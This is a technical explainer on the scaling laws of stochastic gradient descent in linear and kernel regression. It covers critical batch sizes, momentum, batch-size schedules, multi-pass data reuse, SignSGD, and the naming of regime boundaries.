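With a batch size of D^b, the data-scaling exponent is the smaller of sq/(sq+1) and s(1−b). The boundary between the regimes is the value of s at which these two are equal, and it rises with batch size. For q = 4, the boundary is 0.75 with single samples, 1 with batches of D^0.2 and 1.75 with batches of D^0.5.

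### An example with s = 1 and q = 4

This task is noise-limited at batch size 1, and its critical batch size grows as D^0.2.

| Batch size | Steps | Best peak learning rate | Signal term | Noise term | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D^(−0.2) | D^(−0.8) | D^(−0.8) | 0.8 |
| D^0.1 | D^0.9 | D^(−0.1) | D^(−0.8) | D^(−0.8) | 0.8 |
| D^0.2 | D^0.8 | constant | D^(−0.8) | D^(−0.8) | 0.8 |
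| D^0.5 | D^0.5 | constant | D^(−0.5) | D^(−0.875) | 0.5 |

Ignoring constants, the critical batch size at a million samples is about 16, so the run needs about 63,000 steps. With batches of 1,000, the signal term alone is 0.001, and the total risk is about 30 times its small-batch value. A thousandfold increase in data multiplies the critical batch size by only 4 and the number of steps by about 250.

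If the batch size B stays fixed while D increases, the regime changes in the other direction, from signal-limited to noise-limited. The change happens when the critical batch size reaches B, which for this task takes about B^5 samples, or about a million for B = 16. The log-log slope is 1 below this budget and 0.8 above it.

The tolerance affects the constant. In the two-term formula for this task, accepting a risk 20% above the minimum allows a batch about three times as large as the largest one that reaches the minimum. Wang and colleagues used a 20% tolerance in their simulations of this task and found that the critical batch size grew more slowly with D for SGD than for SignSGD. Their theorem requires a tolerance large enough to account for its unknown constants, so it doesn't cover 20% specifically.

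The critical batch size also depends on the kernel. For a fixed target, the product sq is fixed, and the critical exponent is 1 − q/(sq+1). For the triangle wave, where sq = 3, the critical batch size is constant at q = 4 and grows as D^0.5 at q = 2. The data-scaling exponent is 0.75 with both kernels, but the higher-capacity kernel (q = 2) needs only about D^0.5 steps instead of D.

### The linear learning-rate rule

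Up to the critical batch size, the best peak learning rate is proportional to B:

η_peak ≈ B × D^(−1+1/(s+1/q)).

Doubling the batch size and the learning rate together leaves T unchanged, so both terms of the risk stay the same. Each step adds twice as much noise, but there are half as many steps.

The rule stops working at the critical batch size, where the learning rate reaches the stability ceiling. With s = 1, q = 4 and a million samples, the peak learning rate is about 0.06 for single samples and about 1 for batches of 16. Above the critical batch size, the learning rate can't increase further, and larger batches only reduce noise that no longer limits the risk.

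### The same threshold for averaged SGD

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, derived a critical batch size for SGD with a constant learning rate and an average over all the models from the run. They write a for q and b for 1 + sq, and their result is

D^(1−a/min(b, 2a+1)) if b > a, and 1 if b ≤ a.

In the notation used here, the condition b ≤ a becomes s ≤ 1 − 1/q. For s up to 2, the exponent is again 1 − 1/(s+1/q). The minimum takes effect at s = 2. Beyond that point, full averaging no longer benefits from a smoother target, and the exponent stays at (q+1)/(2q+1), which is 5/9 for q = 4.

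The analysis uses Gaussian features and a random target whose average energies follow the power law. For a fixed D, the excess risk depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio, which gives the linear rule directly. The paper's informal summary puts the critical exponent between 0 and 1/2, but the full formula exceeds 1/2 whenever s + 1/q is above 2.

The stability condition in their theorem has two parts. The learning rate must be at most a constant times

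- B divided by the sum of the eigenvalues, which keeps multiplicative noise under control
- 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which prevents overshooting along the strongest direction.

Only the first limit rises with B. If it is the lower one at batch size 1, the ceiling rises with B until the two limits meet. A signal-limited task can therefore use slightly larger batches without increasing the excess risk, up to about the ratio of the eigenvalue sum to the largest eigenvalue. With eigenvalues j^(−q), that ratio is 1.08 for q = 4 and 2.6 for q = 1.5. It doesn't depend on D, so the critical batch size is still constant.

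In their language-model experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured the critical batch size differently, as the batch size at which reaching a target loss takes 20% more steps than perfect scaling would. The two definitions can give different numbers for the same task. On a signal-limited task with s = 0.3, a 20% tolerance in risk allows a batch size of about 1.8, while a 20% tolerance in steps allows only 1.2.

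### What momentum changes

Momentum makes each update depend on the previous one. Polyak momentum adds β(θ_k − θ_(k−1)) to the SGD step, where the momentum factor β is between 0 and 1. Each gradient then keeps moving the weights in later steps. Its total effect is 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1−β) times as large as in plain SGD, which raises the effective learning rate from η to η/(1−β). Nesterov momentum adds the same term but computes the gradient at a look-ahead point, θ_k + β(θ_k − θ_(k−1)).

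In their momentum paper, Wang and colleagues compared both methods with SGD at constant learning rates, using the final model without averaging. In this setting, SGD again has the exponent s/(s+1) and needs an intrinsic time of D^(1/(s+1)), so it can keep this exponent up to a batch size of D^(s/(s+1)).

For B = D^b, the exponents change at three thresholds:

- b₁ = s/(s+1)
- b₂ = (2s+1/q)/(2s+1+1/q)
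- b₃ = (2s+1)/(2s+2).

| Method | Exponent for smaller batches | Exponent for larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | s/(s+1) up to b₁ | s(1−b) |
| Polyak | s/(s+1) up to b₃ | 2s(1−b) |
| Nesterov | s/(s+1) up to b₁ | s(1+(q−1)b)/(sq+1) up to b₂, then 2s(1−b) |

For s = 0.3 and q = 4, the thresholds are 0.23, 0.46 and 0.62. A batch size of D^0.4 is therefore too large for SGD to keep its small-batch exponent, but not for Polyak momentum. A run with this batch size has D^0.6 steps.

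| Method | Effective learning rate | Intrinsic time | Signal term | Noise term | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | constant | D^0.6 | D^(−0.18) | D^(−0.40) | 0.18 |
| Polyak | D^0.17 | D^0.77 | D^(−0.23) | D^(−0.23) | 0.23 |
| Nesterov | D^0.40 | D | D^(−0.30) | D^(−0.30) | 0.30 |

SGD is signal-limited here because its learning rate cannot rise any further. Momentum raises the effective learning rate without making the strongest directions diverge. With Polyak momentum, the errors in those directions oscillate and die away. Multiplicative noise still limits the effective learning rate, but for large batches the limit is about B. With single samples, the limit is of constant order, so momentum doesn't improve the exponent.

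The number of steps imposes a second limit. The oscillations take about 1/(1−β) steps to fade, so the run has to be longer than that. To keep the small-batch balance as B grows, 1/(1−β) has to grow as B/D^(b₁). The run has only D/B steps, so B² must be smaller than D^(1+b₁), which gives b₃ = (1+b₁)/2. Beyond b₃, the largest usable effective learning rate is about D/B, the number of steps, so the intrinsic time is about (D/B)² and the exponent is 2s(1−b).

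Nesterov momentum also reduces the noise. For a quadratic loss, it is equivalent to Polyak momentum with a factor of β(1−ηλ) in a direction with eigenvalue λ. Directions with large λ therefore have less momentum, and their oscillations and noise fade sooner. If e is the effective learning rate and is above 1, the noise term is e^(1/q)/B, compared with e/B for Polyak momentum. Raising the effective learning rate therefore adds much less noise, so a larger batch can improve the exponent until the run becomes too short. The exponent is best at b₂, where it is about 0.32 for s = 0.3 and q = 4. This is slightly above 0.3, the limit for one-pass SGD with any learning-rate schedule.

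Wang and colleagues tested this task with batch sizes of 1, D^0.4 and D^0.8, and the measured slopes closely matched the predictions. At D^0.8, the predicted exponents are 0.06 for SGD and 0.12 for both kinds of momentum.

### Why the two sets of thresholds differ

For s = 0.3 and q = 4, SGD's critical batch size stays constant as D grows if the learning rate decays, but grows as D^0.23 if the learning rate is constant. For s = 1 and q = 4, it grows as D^0.2 with decay and D^0.5 without. A constant learning rate leaves more noise at the end of the run, T/D compared with T^(1/q)/D for good decay. The extra noise makes the best intrinsic time shorter, so SGD can reach it with fewer steps and larger batches.

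If a schedule ends like (1 − x)^p and s is at least 1 − 1/α, with α = min(q, p+1) as before, the same argument gives a critical exponent of 1 − 1/(s+1/α). For a constant learning rate, α = 1 and the exponent is s/(s+1).

A constant learning rate has a larger critical batch size than good decay, but this is not an advantage because its risk at small batch sizes is higher. With s = 1 and q = 4, a constant learning rate gives an exponent of 0.5 for all batch sizes up to D^0.5. With good decay, the exponent is 0.8 up to D^0.2 and then falls steadily to 0.5 at D^0.5. For larger batch sizes D^b, both schedules are signal-limited and have the same exponent, 1 − b.

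Zhang and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant, but averaging the models removes most of the recent noise, so their threshold matches the one for decaying schedules. Wang and colleagues leave open how a decaying learning rate affects SGD with momentum.

### Batch sizes that change during training

Instead of lowering the learning rate near the end, SGD can reduce noise by increasing the batch size. In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang and colleagues derived the best batch-size schedule for a constant learning rate. With B(t) as the batch size at intrinsic time t, and constants omitted, the problem is to choose T and B(t) to minimise

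T^(−s) + ∫_0^T K(T − t)/B(t) dt,

while the integral of B(t) equals D and B(t) never falls below a minimum B_min. The minimum represents hardware that needs at least one example per device.

This is the same optimisation as for learning-rate schedules, with 1/B(t) in place of the learning rate. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again gives a smallest noise term of T^(1/q)/D, and the schedule that reaches it is

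B(t) ∝ √K(T − t) ≈ (T − t + 1)^(−(1−1/(2q))).

The batch size should grow throughout the run, slowly at first and very quickly at the end. For q = 4, the last 1/256 of the steps use about half the samples. The best learning-rate schedule spreads its samples over intrinsic time in the same way.

On noise-limited tasks, the best T is again D^(1/(s+1/q)), and the risk falls at the minimax rate. At a constant learning rate, the number of steps is proportional to T, so a run with s = 1 and q = 4 takes about D^0.8 steps. The batch size starts at about D^0.2, the critical batch size, and ends at about D^0.9. This schedule takes many fewer steps than training on single samples with a decaying learning rate. But a fixed batch at the critical size with a decaying learning rate also needs about D^0.8 steps, so growing the batch during training saves at most a constant factor over a fixed batch.

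On signal-limited tasks, the minimum batch size, B_min, becomes the constraint. The best schedule stays at B_min for most of the run to maximise the number of steps, then grows according to the same formula. The growth phase trades lost intrinsic time against leftover noise in the same way as the decay phase of the best learning-rate schedule, so its share of the intrinsic time shrinks as the same power of D. With s = 0.3, q = 4 and a million samples, the batch size ends at about D^0.65, or 8,000. The run still takes a number of steps proportional to D, so a growing batch doesn't substantially shorten training on these tasks.

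Changing the batch size often is inconvenient, so Wang and colleagues also analysed a single switch between two fixed sizes. The best schedule uses the larger batch from the start for noise-limited tasks with large D, and switches to it late for signal-limited tasks. In the signal-limited case, the fraction of samples left at the switch shrinks as the same power of D as the growth phase does. This result covers only when to switch. With a constant learning rate and a bounded batch size, the noise term doesn't fall to zero, so the excess risk stops following a power law.

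### Why a late switch costs little

Suppose two runs use the same constant learning rate, but one uses small batches and the other large ones. At any step they have covered the same intrinsic time, so their signal terms are equal and the difference in risk comes entirely from noise. When the small-batch run switches to large batches, its extra noise starts to fade. After a further intrinsic time δ, the gap in risk has shrunk by a factor of about δ^(1−1/q).

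If the switch happens at intrinsic time t, the gap becomes small compared with the signal term t^(−s) after about

δ ≈ t^(s/(1−1/q)).

For s = 0.3 and q = 4, the exponent is 0.4, so a run that switches at t = 10,000 needs only about 40 more units of intrinsic time to catch up, ignoring constants. It ends with nearly the same risk as the large-batch run but uses far fewer samples. Wang and colleagues call this "fast catch-up". On a noise-limited task, the exponent is at least 1, with equality at the boundary, so catching up takes at least as long as all the training before the switch. For example, the exponent is 1.33 when s = 1 and q = 4.

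### Batch growth with a decaying learning rate

The case for late growth depends on the constant learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) studied changing batch sizes under a WSD schedule with a fixed number of steps. The batch sizes then don't affect the signal term, so the only choice is how to divide the samples among the steps. The paper defines the influence of a step as the noise it would leave in the final risk with a batch of one, which is about η²K(R) when the remaining intrinsic time is R. The noise term is smallest when each batch is proportional to the square root of this influence.

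Influence rises during the plateau because SGD has less time left to remove the noise. It can fall during the decay because the steps become smaller. In one 512-step example with an average batch size of 8, the best batch size rose to 23 at the end of the plateau and then shrank. This example comes from training that reuses samples, where the same rule holds.

In one-pass simulations with q = 2 and s = 0.25, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of dividing 512 samples among 64 steps. The best allocation reduced the noise term to 0.68 times its constant-batch value, while starting with small batches and ending with large ones raised it to 1.50 times that value. Late growth can therefore do harm when the learning rate is already falling and the number of steps is fixed. This is consistent with the late-switching result, which relies on small batches to allow extra steps.

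The square-root rule also explains why the batch size could stay constant in the earlier results for learning-rate schedules. Under the best power decay, η²K(R) is the same at every step, so every step has the same influence and equal batches are optimal.

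## Is the signal-limited rate a limit of the data or of one-pass SGD?

For s = 0.3 and q = 4, the excess risk of one-pass SGD falls as D^(−0.30), while the minimax rate is D^(−0.545). If we ignore constants, a million samples give a risk of about 0.016 at the SGD rate and 0.0005 at the minimax rate. One-pass SGD would need about 80 billion samples to reach the lower risk.

One-pass SGD falls behind because its intrinsic time T cannot exceed about D. This limit comes from the algorithm, because SGD can take more steps by reusing samples, and other algorithms can learn more from each step.

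### Extra passes as extra intrinsic time

Suppose SGD takes L steps on D samples, with L larger than D. At the highest stable learning rate, T is about L, so the two main terms of the risk become

L^(−s) + L^(1/q)/D.

The noise term still contains D, the number of distinct samples. A reused sample has the same label error every time, so further passes cannot average it out.

The two terms balance at L = D^(q/(1+sq)), where both are of order D^(−sq/(sq+1)), the minimax rate. Dividing L by D gives the number of passes:

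D^((q−1−sq)/(1+sq)).

For s = 0.3 and q = 4, this is D^0.82, or about 280 passes over a thousand samples and 81,000 over a million. The number of passes grows with D because the labels can resolve more directions as the dataset grows, and each new direction takes longer to learn than the last. At the boundary the exponent is zero, so one pass is enough.

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved that averaged SGD reaches the minimax rate with this number of passes on a subset of signal-limited problems. Their version draws a random sample from the dataset at every step and keeps the learning rate constant. They compared it with full-batch gradient descent on the same data, because the single-pass proofs fail when samples are reused. Once the dataset is fixed, the only randomness is in which sample is drawn at each step, and these draws are independent. The difference between the two algorithms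 therefore follows an SGD recursion to which the single-pass tools apply.

### The extra condition on the features

The subset consists of problems whose features satisfy an additional condition. For some μ between 0 and 1, the sum

Σ_j φ_j(x)² / λ_j^(1−μ)

must stay below a fixed constant at every input x. With μ = 1, the condition only requires K(x, x) to be bounded, which the theorem assumes anyway. A smaller μ gives the weak directions more weight and makes the condition stricter. The average of the sum over all inputs is Σ λ_j^μ, so under an exact power law μ has to be above 1/q. The waves on the circle satisfy the condition for every such μ, because no wave's square is ever more than twice its mean.

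The condition matters because SGD can learn a direction only if the samples represent it. If a few rare inputs account for most of a direction's mean square, a dataset may contain none of them, and repeating the dataset will not help. The condition ensures that D samples represent the directions with eigenvalues down to about D^(−1/μ), so extra steps remain useful up to about L = D^(1/μ).

If μ is below s + 1/q, SGD reaches the minimax rate before this limit. Otherwise it has to stop at the limit, where the risk is about D^(−s/μ), up to logarithmic factors. For s = 0.3 and q = 4, the outcomes are:

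| μ | Useful steps | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0.25 | D^1.82 | 0.545 |
| 0.8 | D^1.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 | D | 0.30 |

Without the extra condition, μ = 1 and the theorem guarantees no better rate for multiple passes than for one, though more passes could still help. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues list the best possible rate in the signal-limited regime as unknown when the features are only assumed to be bounded. Even with the extra condition, their proof that no method does better covers only the case where μ is at most s.

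### The discontinuous target and the test of the number of passes

For the step-function example with q = 2, which lies on the boundary, the formula gives a constant number of passes. Multiple passes help when the kernel is smoother. At q = 4, the step function has an exponent of 0.25 with one pass, and about D passes raise it to 0.5.

They used four kernels to test the number of passes on a target whose energies also fall as k^(−2), so that sq = 1. For each sample size from 100 to 1,000, they found the number of steps that gave the lowest test error, averaging over 100 repetitions. With more steps, the error rose again because the model had begun to fit the label noise.

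| q | s | Regime | Predicted growth of the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | noise-limited | D |
| 2 | 0.5 | boundary | D |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | signal-limited | D^1.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | signal-limited | D^1.5 |

The measured growth was close to the prediction in all four cases. Going through the samples in a fixed order, or reshuffling them before each pass, gave the same scaling. The test covers only a tenfold range of sample sizes, over which the predicted number of passes grows by a factor of 1.8 for q = 2.5 and 3.2 for q = 3. It also checks only when to stop, not how fast the risk falls.

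### When a repeated sample is worth a new one

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, studied the final model of multi-pass SGD with Gaussian features and a decaying learning rate. They proved that on signal-limited tasks, the risk after L steps is of order L^(−s), up to logarithmic factors, as long as L is at most about D^(q/(1+sq)) and the model has enough weights. One-pass SGD on L fresh samples has the same rate. So until the noise term grows as large as L^(−s), a repeated sample reduces the risk as much as a new one, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

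Drawing samples at random adds a third error, which they call the fluctuation: the extra risk of SGD compared with full-batch gradient descent on the same data. For learning rate η, it is about

η T^(−(1−1/q)),

plus a smaller multiple of the noise term. This falls faster than the signal term T^(−s) exactly when s is below 1 − 1/q, so random sampling does not affect the rate on signal-limited tasks. On noise-limited tasks with s below 1, their bounds give multi-pass SGD the same exponent as a single pass.

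Their simulation used q = 2 and s = 0.25, with 10,000 features compressed into 1,000 weights. The predicted exponents are 0.25 for one pass and 0.33 for about D^(1/3) passes, and the fitted slopes were close to these values. The improvement from extra passes disappeared when the dataset was so large that the number of weights limited the risk.

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) measure the value of repetition by an effective reuse rate. If K passes over a dataset give the same risk as one pass over a dataset five times as large, the rate is 5. In the cases they solved, the rate is close to K when K is small, then levels off at a value that grows with the size of the dataset.

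One of these cases has no label noise, so only missing information can stop SGD from improving. Each input contains a single feature, and some features are much rarer than others. In their simulation, the i-th feature appears with frequency proportional to i^(−3.5) and has eigenvalue proportional to i^(−4.5). A dataset of D samples contains roughly the first D^(1/3.5) features, and SGD learns them all in about D^(4.5/3.5) steps, or D^0.286 passes. Further passes cannot teach it features that never appeared. The measured reuse rate levelled off at a value that grew as D^0.279. The condition used by Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues gives the same limit, because these features satisfy it only for μ of at least 3.5/4.5, and at that smallest μ, D^(1/μ) is D^(4.5/3.5).

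In another case, with a finite number of features, the reuse rate levels off at a multiple of log D. Yan and colleagues attribute this logarithm to their constant learning rate. A single pass with a decaying learning rate comes within a constant factor of the best possible risk, so repetition appears to help mostly because the constant rate is a poor schedule. On signal-limited tasks, however, no schedule lets a single pass of SGD beat D^(−s).

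Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens (word fragments), repeating each dataset up to 100 times, and compared the results with a run on 200 billion fresh tokens. The reuse rate fell to three quarters of the number of passes after 4.8 passes over 500 million tokens, 5.2 over a billion and 5.8 over two billion. Muennighoff and colleagues had assumed in an earlier formula that the value of repetition does not depend on the size of the dataset. Yan and colleagues fitted a logarithm to the increase with dataset size, but over such a narrow range a power law with an exponent of about 0.14 would fit these three values almost as well.

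### Mini-batches with reused data

In one-pass training, larger batches mean fewer steps. Data reuse removes this constraint, because the number of steps no longer depends on how many samples each one uses. Chen and colleagues split the risk of multi-pass SGD into the risk of full-batch gradient descent and the fluctuation around it. With the number of steps and the learning rates fixed, the batch size affects only the fluctuation, which is proportional to

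(D − B) / (B(D − 1)).

This factor is about 1/B for small batches and zero when every batch contains the whole dataset. With 512 samples, it is 0.12 for batches of 8 and 0.014 for batches of 64. The noise term T^(1/q)/D stays the same because it comes from the labels in the dataset.

Their scaling theorem requires T to stay below about D/log D, so it does not cover the long runs that signal-limited tasks need. But the split holds for any number of steps. If the fluctuation is already negligible, as the bounds by Lin and colleagues imply for these tasks, larger batches cannot improve the exponent and can only spread the work of each step over more processors.

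### Gradient descent and ridge regression

Full-batch gradient descent and ridge regression use the whole dataset at once, so the limit T ≈ D doesn't apply to either. Wu and colleagues collected the worst-case rates of all three methods. The table gives the exponents, without the logarithmic factors for SGD.

| Method | s < 1 − 1/q | 1 − 1/q ≤ s ≤ 2 | s > 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | s | sq/(sq+1) | sq/(sq+1) |
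| Ridge regression | sq/(sq+1) | sq/(sq+1) | at most 2q/(2q+1) |
| Gradient descent | sq/(sq+1) | sq/(sq+1) | sq/(sq+1) |

Gradient descent reaches the minimax rate for every s. One-pass SGD falls short of that rate in the first column because of what Wu and colleagues call its limited optimization power.

Ridge regression, by contrast, leaves too much error in the strong directions. A penalty λ leaves a share λ/(λ_j + λ) of the error in direction j, so even the strongest direction keeps a risk of order λ². The exponent therefore stops improving once s exceeds 2, as it does for SGD that averages all its models. For q = 4 and s = 3, the exponent is 0.89 for ridge regression and 0.92 for the other two methods. Gradient descent removes the error in strong directions exponentially fast. On every problem Wu and colleagues consider, gradient descent stopped at T = 1/λ has at most a constant times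 the risk of ridge regression.

These results need a different condition on the features. The components along different directions must be independent and, once each is rescaled to unit size, have light tails. Gaussian features meet this condition, but they are unbounded and so violate the one used by Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues. The waves satisfy that earlier condition because they are bounded, but they are not independent, since a single input x determines all of them. Data-reusing methods can therefore reach the minimax rate in both settings, though the proofs are separate.

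In the counterexample by Wu and colleagues, where gradient descent does worse than SGD, the target lies in the only direction with a sizeable eigenvalue, D^(−0.9), and at least D² other directions have tiny eigenvalues. Each sample then has a direction that it shares with almost no other sample, and gradient descent uses this direction to fit part of the sample's label. The risk of gradient descent therefore cannot fall faster than D^(−0.2), however long it runs, while the risk of SGD eventually falls as (log D)/D. With the learning rates in their theorem, SGD still has about three quarters of its initial risk after a million samples, and a rough calculation suggests that it overtakes gradient descent at about 10^30 samples.

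### Reaching the minimax rate in one pass

SGD can beat D^(−s) without reusing data. The limit applies when every direction has the same learning rate. A preconditioner gives different directions different learning rates, so it can speed up learning in the weak ones.

The earlier results for different kernels show what this could achieve if the eigendirections are known. With s = 0.3 and q = 4 again, multiplying the j-th feature by j^0.9 changes its eigenvalue from j^(−4) to j^(−2.2). The target's energies stay the same, so sq is still 1.2 and s rises to 1.2/2.2 ≈ 0.545. The new problem lies exactly on the boundary, and one-pass SGD solves it at the minimax rate. The eigenvalues still have a finite sum, so the stability ceiling remains constant.

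This calculation uses the eigendirections and both exponents, which are usually unknown. Some algorithms speed up learning along the weak directions without this information. Nesterov momentum speeds it up slightly with large batches, and SignSGD speeds it up much more.

### How SignSGD halves the capacity exponent

SignSGD keeps only the signs of the gradient's coordinates, so every weight moves by η at every step. Suppose the coordinates are the eigendirections, the batch size is 1 and label noise with σ = 1 dominates. The gradient in direction j then has mean λ_j u_j, where u_j is the current error in that direction, and a standard deviation of about √λ_j.

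When the mean is small compared with the noise, the sign is almost a coin toss, with a slight bias towards the correct direction. For Gaussian noise, the average sign is

√(2/π) × λ_j u_j / √λ_j ≈ 0.8 √λ_j u_j.

The error in direction j therefore shrinks at a speed proportional to √λ_j instead of λ_j. With q = 4, SGD learns the first direction 10,000 times as fast as the tenth, and SignSGD only 100 times as fast. Wang and colleagues call this effect noise-induced preconditioning, because SignSGD divides each gradient by a scale set by the noise.

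Since √λ_j is about j^(−q/2), SignSGD behaves like SGD on a problem with capacity exponent q/2. The noise fits this description as well. A sign that is nearly a coin toss has a variance of about 1 in every direction, which is what SGD noise becomes after dividing by √λ_j. The target's energies do not change, so the product sq stays fixed and the source exponent doubles to 2s. Substituting q/2 for q and 2s for s in the formulas for SGD gives

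- signal term: T^(−2s)
- forgetting kernel: τ^(−(2−2/q))
- noise term with good decay: T^(2/q)/D.

SignSGD learns the target faster than SGD in intrinsic time, but it also forgets noise more slowly. The same substitution gives its data-scaling exponent,

min(2s, sq/(sq+1)),

and moves the boundary to 2s = 1 − 2/q, or s = 1/2 − 1/q. This adds a third regime, which Wang and colleagues call "super hard".

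| Source exponent | SGD | SignSGD | Example with q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 1 − 1/q | sq/(sq+1) | sq/(sq+1) | s = 1: both 0.8 |
| 1/2 − 1/q ≤ s < 1 − 1/q | s | sq/(sq+1) | s = 0.3: 0.30 and 0.545 |
| s < 1/2 − 1/q | s | 2s | s = 0.1: 0.1 and 0.2 |

In the middle regime, SignSGD reaches the minimax rate in one pass because it learns about as many directions as can be estimated from the labels. Like SGD, it is signal-limited in the third regime. For s = 0.1, SignSGD's exponent is 0.2, which is twice SGD's but below the minimax value of 0.286.

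Wang and colleagues proved these rates for a continuous-time model of SignSGD with Gaussian gradient noise, and showed that no learning-rate schedule does better in that model. Their simulations of the discrete algorithm agree with the predicted advantage at s = 0.3. The minimax bound applies to actual samples, so the match between the two rates depends on how accurately the continuous model describes the discrete algorithm.

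### Larger batches for SignSGD

Averaging B samples divides the noise by √B, which makes the sign more reliable and multiplies its average by √B. The intrinsic time of SignSGD is therefore √B times the sum of the learning rates. Stability requires η√B to stay below a constant, so T can be at most about the number of steps, D/B. The best T is D^(1/(2s+2/q)), whatever the batch size, and SignSGD can reach it as long as B is at most about

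D^(1 − 1/(2s+2/q)).

For s = 1 and q = 4, the critical batch size of SignSGD grows as D^0.6, compared with D^0.2 for SGD. With a million samples and constants ignored, SignSGD can use batches of about 4,000 and finish in 250 steps, while SGD needs about 63,000 steps. The data-scaling exponent is 0.8 for both, so the benefit of SignSGD on noise-limited tasks is that it takes fewer steps. For s = 0.3, its critical batch size grows only as D^0.09, and in the third regime it is constant.

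Up to the critical batch size, the best learning rate for SignSGD grows as √B. At the start of training, errors can be so large that the gradient's sign is almost certain, and the weights then move at a fixed speed that the formulas above do not describe. The theorem covers s below 3/2 − 1/q. For larger s, a run at the critical batch size can be too short to leave this early phase.

### What happens when the structure is missing

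The derivation requires the coordinates to be the eigendirections and the noise variance in each direction to be proportional to its eigenvalue. The second condition follows from using the squared loss with label noise. The first depends on the basis used for the features. Unlike SGD, SignSGD behaves differently when the features are rotated, because the sign of a coordinate depends on the choice of axes.

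Wang and colleagues removed each property in turn, keeping the data budget and total noise energy fixed and retuning the learning rates. One experiment set the noise covariance proportional to H^a and varied a from 0, where all directions have equal noise, to 1, where the noise matches the curvature. SignSGD had an advantage only when a was close to 1. The calculation above explains the direction of this result. The noise in direction j has a standard deviation proportional to λ_j^(a/2), so the error shrinks at a speed proportional to λ_j^(1−a/2). At a = 0 this speed is proportional to λ_j, and taking the sign no longer speeds up the weak directions relative to the strong ones.

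The other experiment rotated the features by increasing amounts, and the advantage weakened as the covariance matrix became less diagonal. A strong rotation mixes strong and weak directions in every coordinate, so all coordinates have similar noise. Dividing by that noise then changes little except the overall learning rate.

### What the better exponents cost

One-pass SGD takes little compute and needs no special structure, so one could argue that its rate is the one that matters in practice. The point about compute is largely correct when the alternative is extra passes. The table compares the methods for s = 0.3 and q = 4, counting one gradient evaluation each time an algorithm processes a sample.

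| Method | Gradient evaluations | Exponent in D |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | D | 0.30 |
| Multi-pass SGD | D^1.82 | 0.545 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | D^2.82 | 0.545 |
| SignSGD, one pass | D | 0.545 |

With 10,000 samples, multi-pass SGD takes about 19 million steps. One-pass SGD would reach a risk of the same order in the same number of steps, but it would need about 19 million fresh samples, so reusing samples reduces the data needed without reducing the computation.

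Lin and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where the model size can also be chosen. If the computing budget C is the number of steps times the number of weights, the best excess risk is about C^(−sq/(q+1)) with or without data reuse. To reach it, one-pass SGD needs C^(q/(q+1)) samples, while multi-pass SGD needs only C^((1+sq)/(q+1)). For s = 0.3, q = 4 and C = 10^10, that is 100 million samples for one-pass SGD and about 25,000 for multi-pass SGD. Which algorithm is better depends on whether data or computation is scarcer.

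An implicit kernel requires even more computation, because every step has to evaluate a sum over the stored samples. Multi-pass SGD then takes about D^2.82 operations in this example, hardly fewer than the roughly D³ needed to solve the ridge regression equations directly. One-pass SGD takes about D² operations.

SignSGD adds almost no computation, but it needs explicit features as well as suitable coordinates. SGD can store one coefficient per sample only because every update is a multiple of φ(x). Taking signs removes this property, so SignSGD has to store and update every weight, and an infinite list of features has to be truncated.

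## Which other regime boundaries have similar names?

The boundary at s = 1 − 1/q is specific to one-pass SGD with batch size 1, label noise of constant size, a growing data budget D and a schedule retuned for each D. Other papers use terms such as "noise-dominated", "easy" and "variance-limited" for boundaries in other settings, and the same task can fall on different sides of different boundaries.

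Three tasks with q = 4 illustrate the differences. In the setting above, the task with s = 0.3 is signal-limited, and the tasks with s = 1 and s = 2 are noise-limited.

### Perfect labels and a constant learning rate

Varre, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime*, studied SGD on noiseless labels with a learning rate that stays fixed as the number of steps grows. The only noise is multiplicative and comes from the random choice of inputs.

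With σ = 0, the functional scaling law becomes

E(t) ≈ t^(−s) + (η/B) ∫_0^t K(t − z) E(z) dz.

The exponent follows from splitting the integral at z = t/2. The late half adds only a fixed multiple of E(t), because K has a finite integral, and this multiple is small when η/B is small. In the early half, t − z is of order t, so K is about t^(−(2−1/q)). It multiplies the integral of the risk over the first half of the run:

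- if s is above 1, that integral stays finite, so the early half adds about (η/B) t^(−(2−1/q))
- if s is below 1, the integral grows as t^(1−s), and the product falls as t^(−s−(1−1/q)), which is faster than the signal term.

The excess risk is therefore about

t^(−s) + (η/B) t^(−(2−1/q)),

and its exponent is the smaller of s and 2 − 1/q. SGD injects most of the noise that matters here near the start, when the model's errors are large, and the noise term shows how slowly it forgets that noise.

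Varre and colleagues proved an upper bound with this exponent for the final model. Earlier work had shown it only for the best model along the run. In their simulations with 300 Gaussian features, the risk followed the predicted slopes of 1 (s = 1, q = 2) and 1.75 (s = 2, q = 4).

*A view of mini-batch SGD via generating functions* calls tasks with s below 2 − 1/q "signal-dominated" and tasks with s above it "noise-dominated". This boundary is 1 higher than 1 − 1/q. With q = 4, the two boundaries are 1.75 and 0.75, so the task with s = 1 is noise-limited when the labels are noisy but signal-dominated when they are perfect.

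A noise-limited task with label noise needs a lower learning rate as D grows, but if the labels are perfect, lowering the rate increases even the noise term. After k steps, the intrinsic time is t = ηk, so the noise term is proportional to η^(−(1−1/q)) k^(−(2−1/q)). For q = 4, halving the learning rate multiplies this term by about 1.7, because the early noise has less intrinsic time to decay. With perfect labels, a constant learning rate safely below the stability ceiling is therefore the right choice in both phases.

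A noise-dominated task can also look signal-dominated for a long time. For s = 2 and q = 4, the two terms are equal at t = (B/η)^4, ignoring constants. With η = 0.1, that takes 100,000 steps with single samples and a billion steps with batches of 10.

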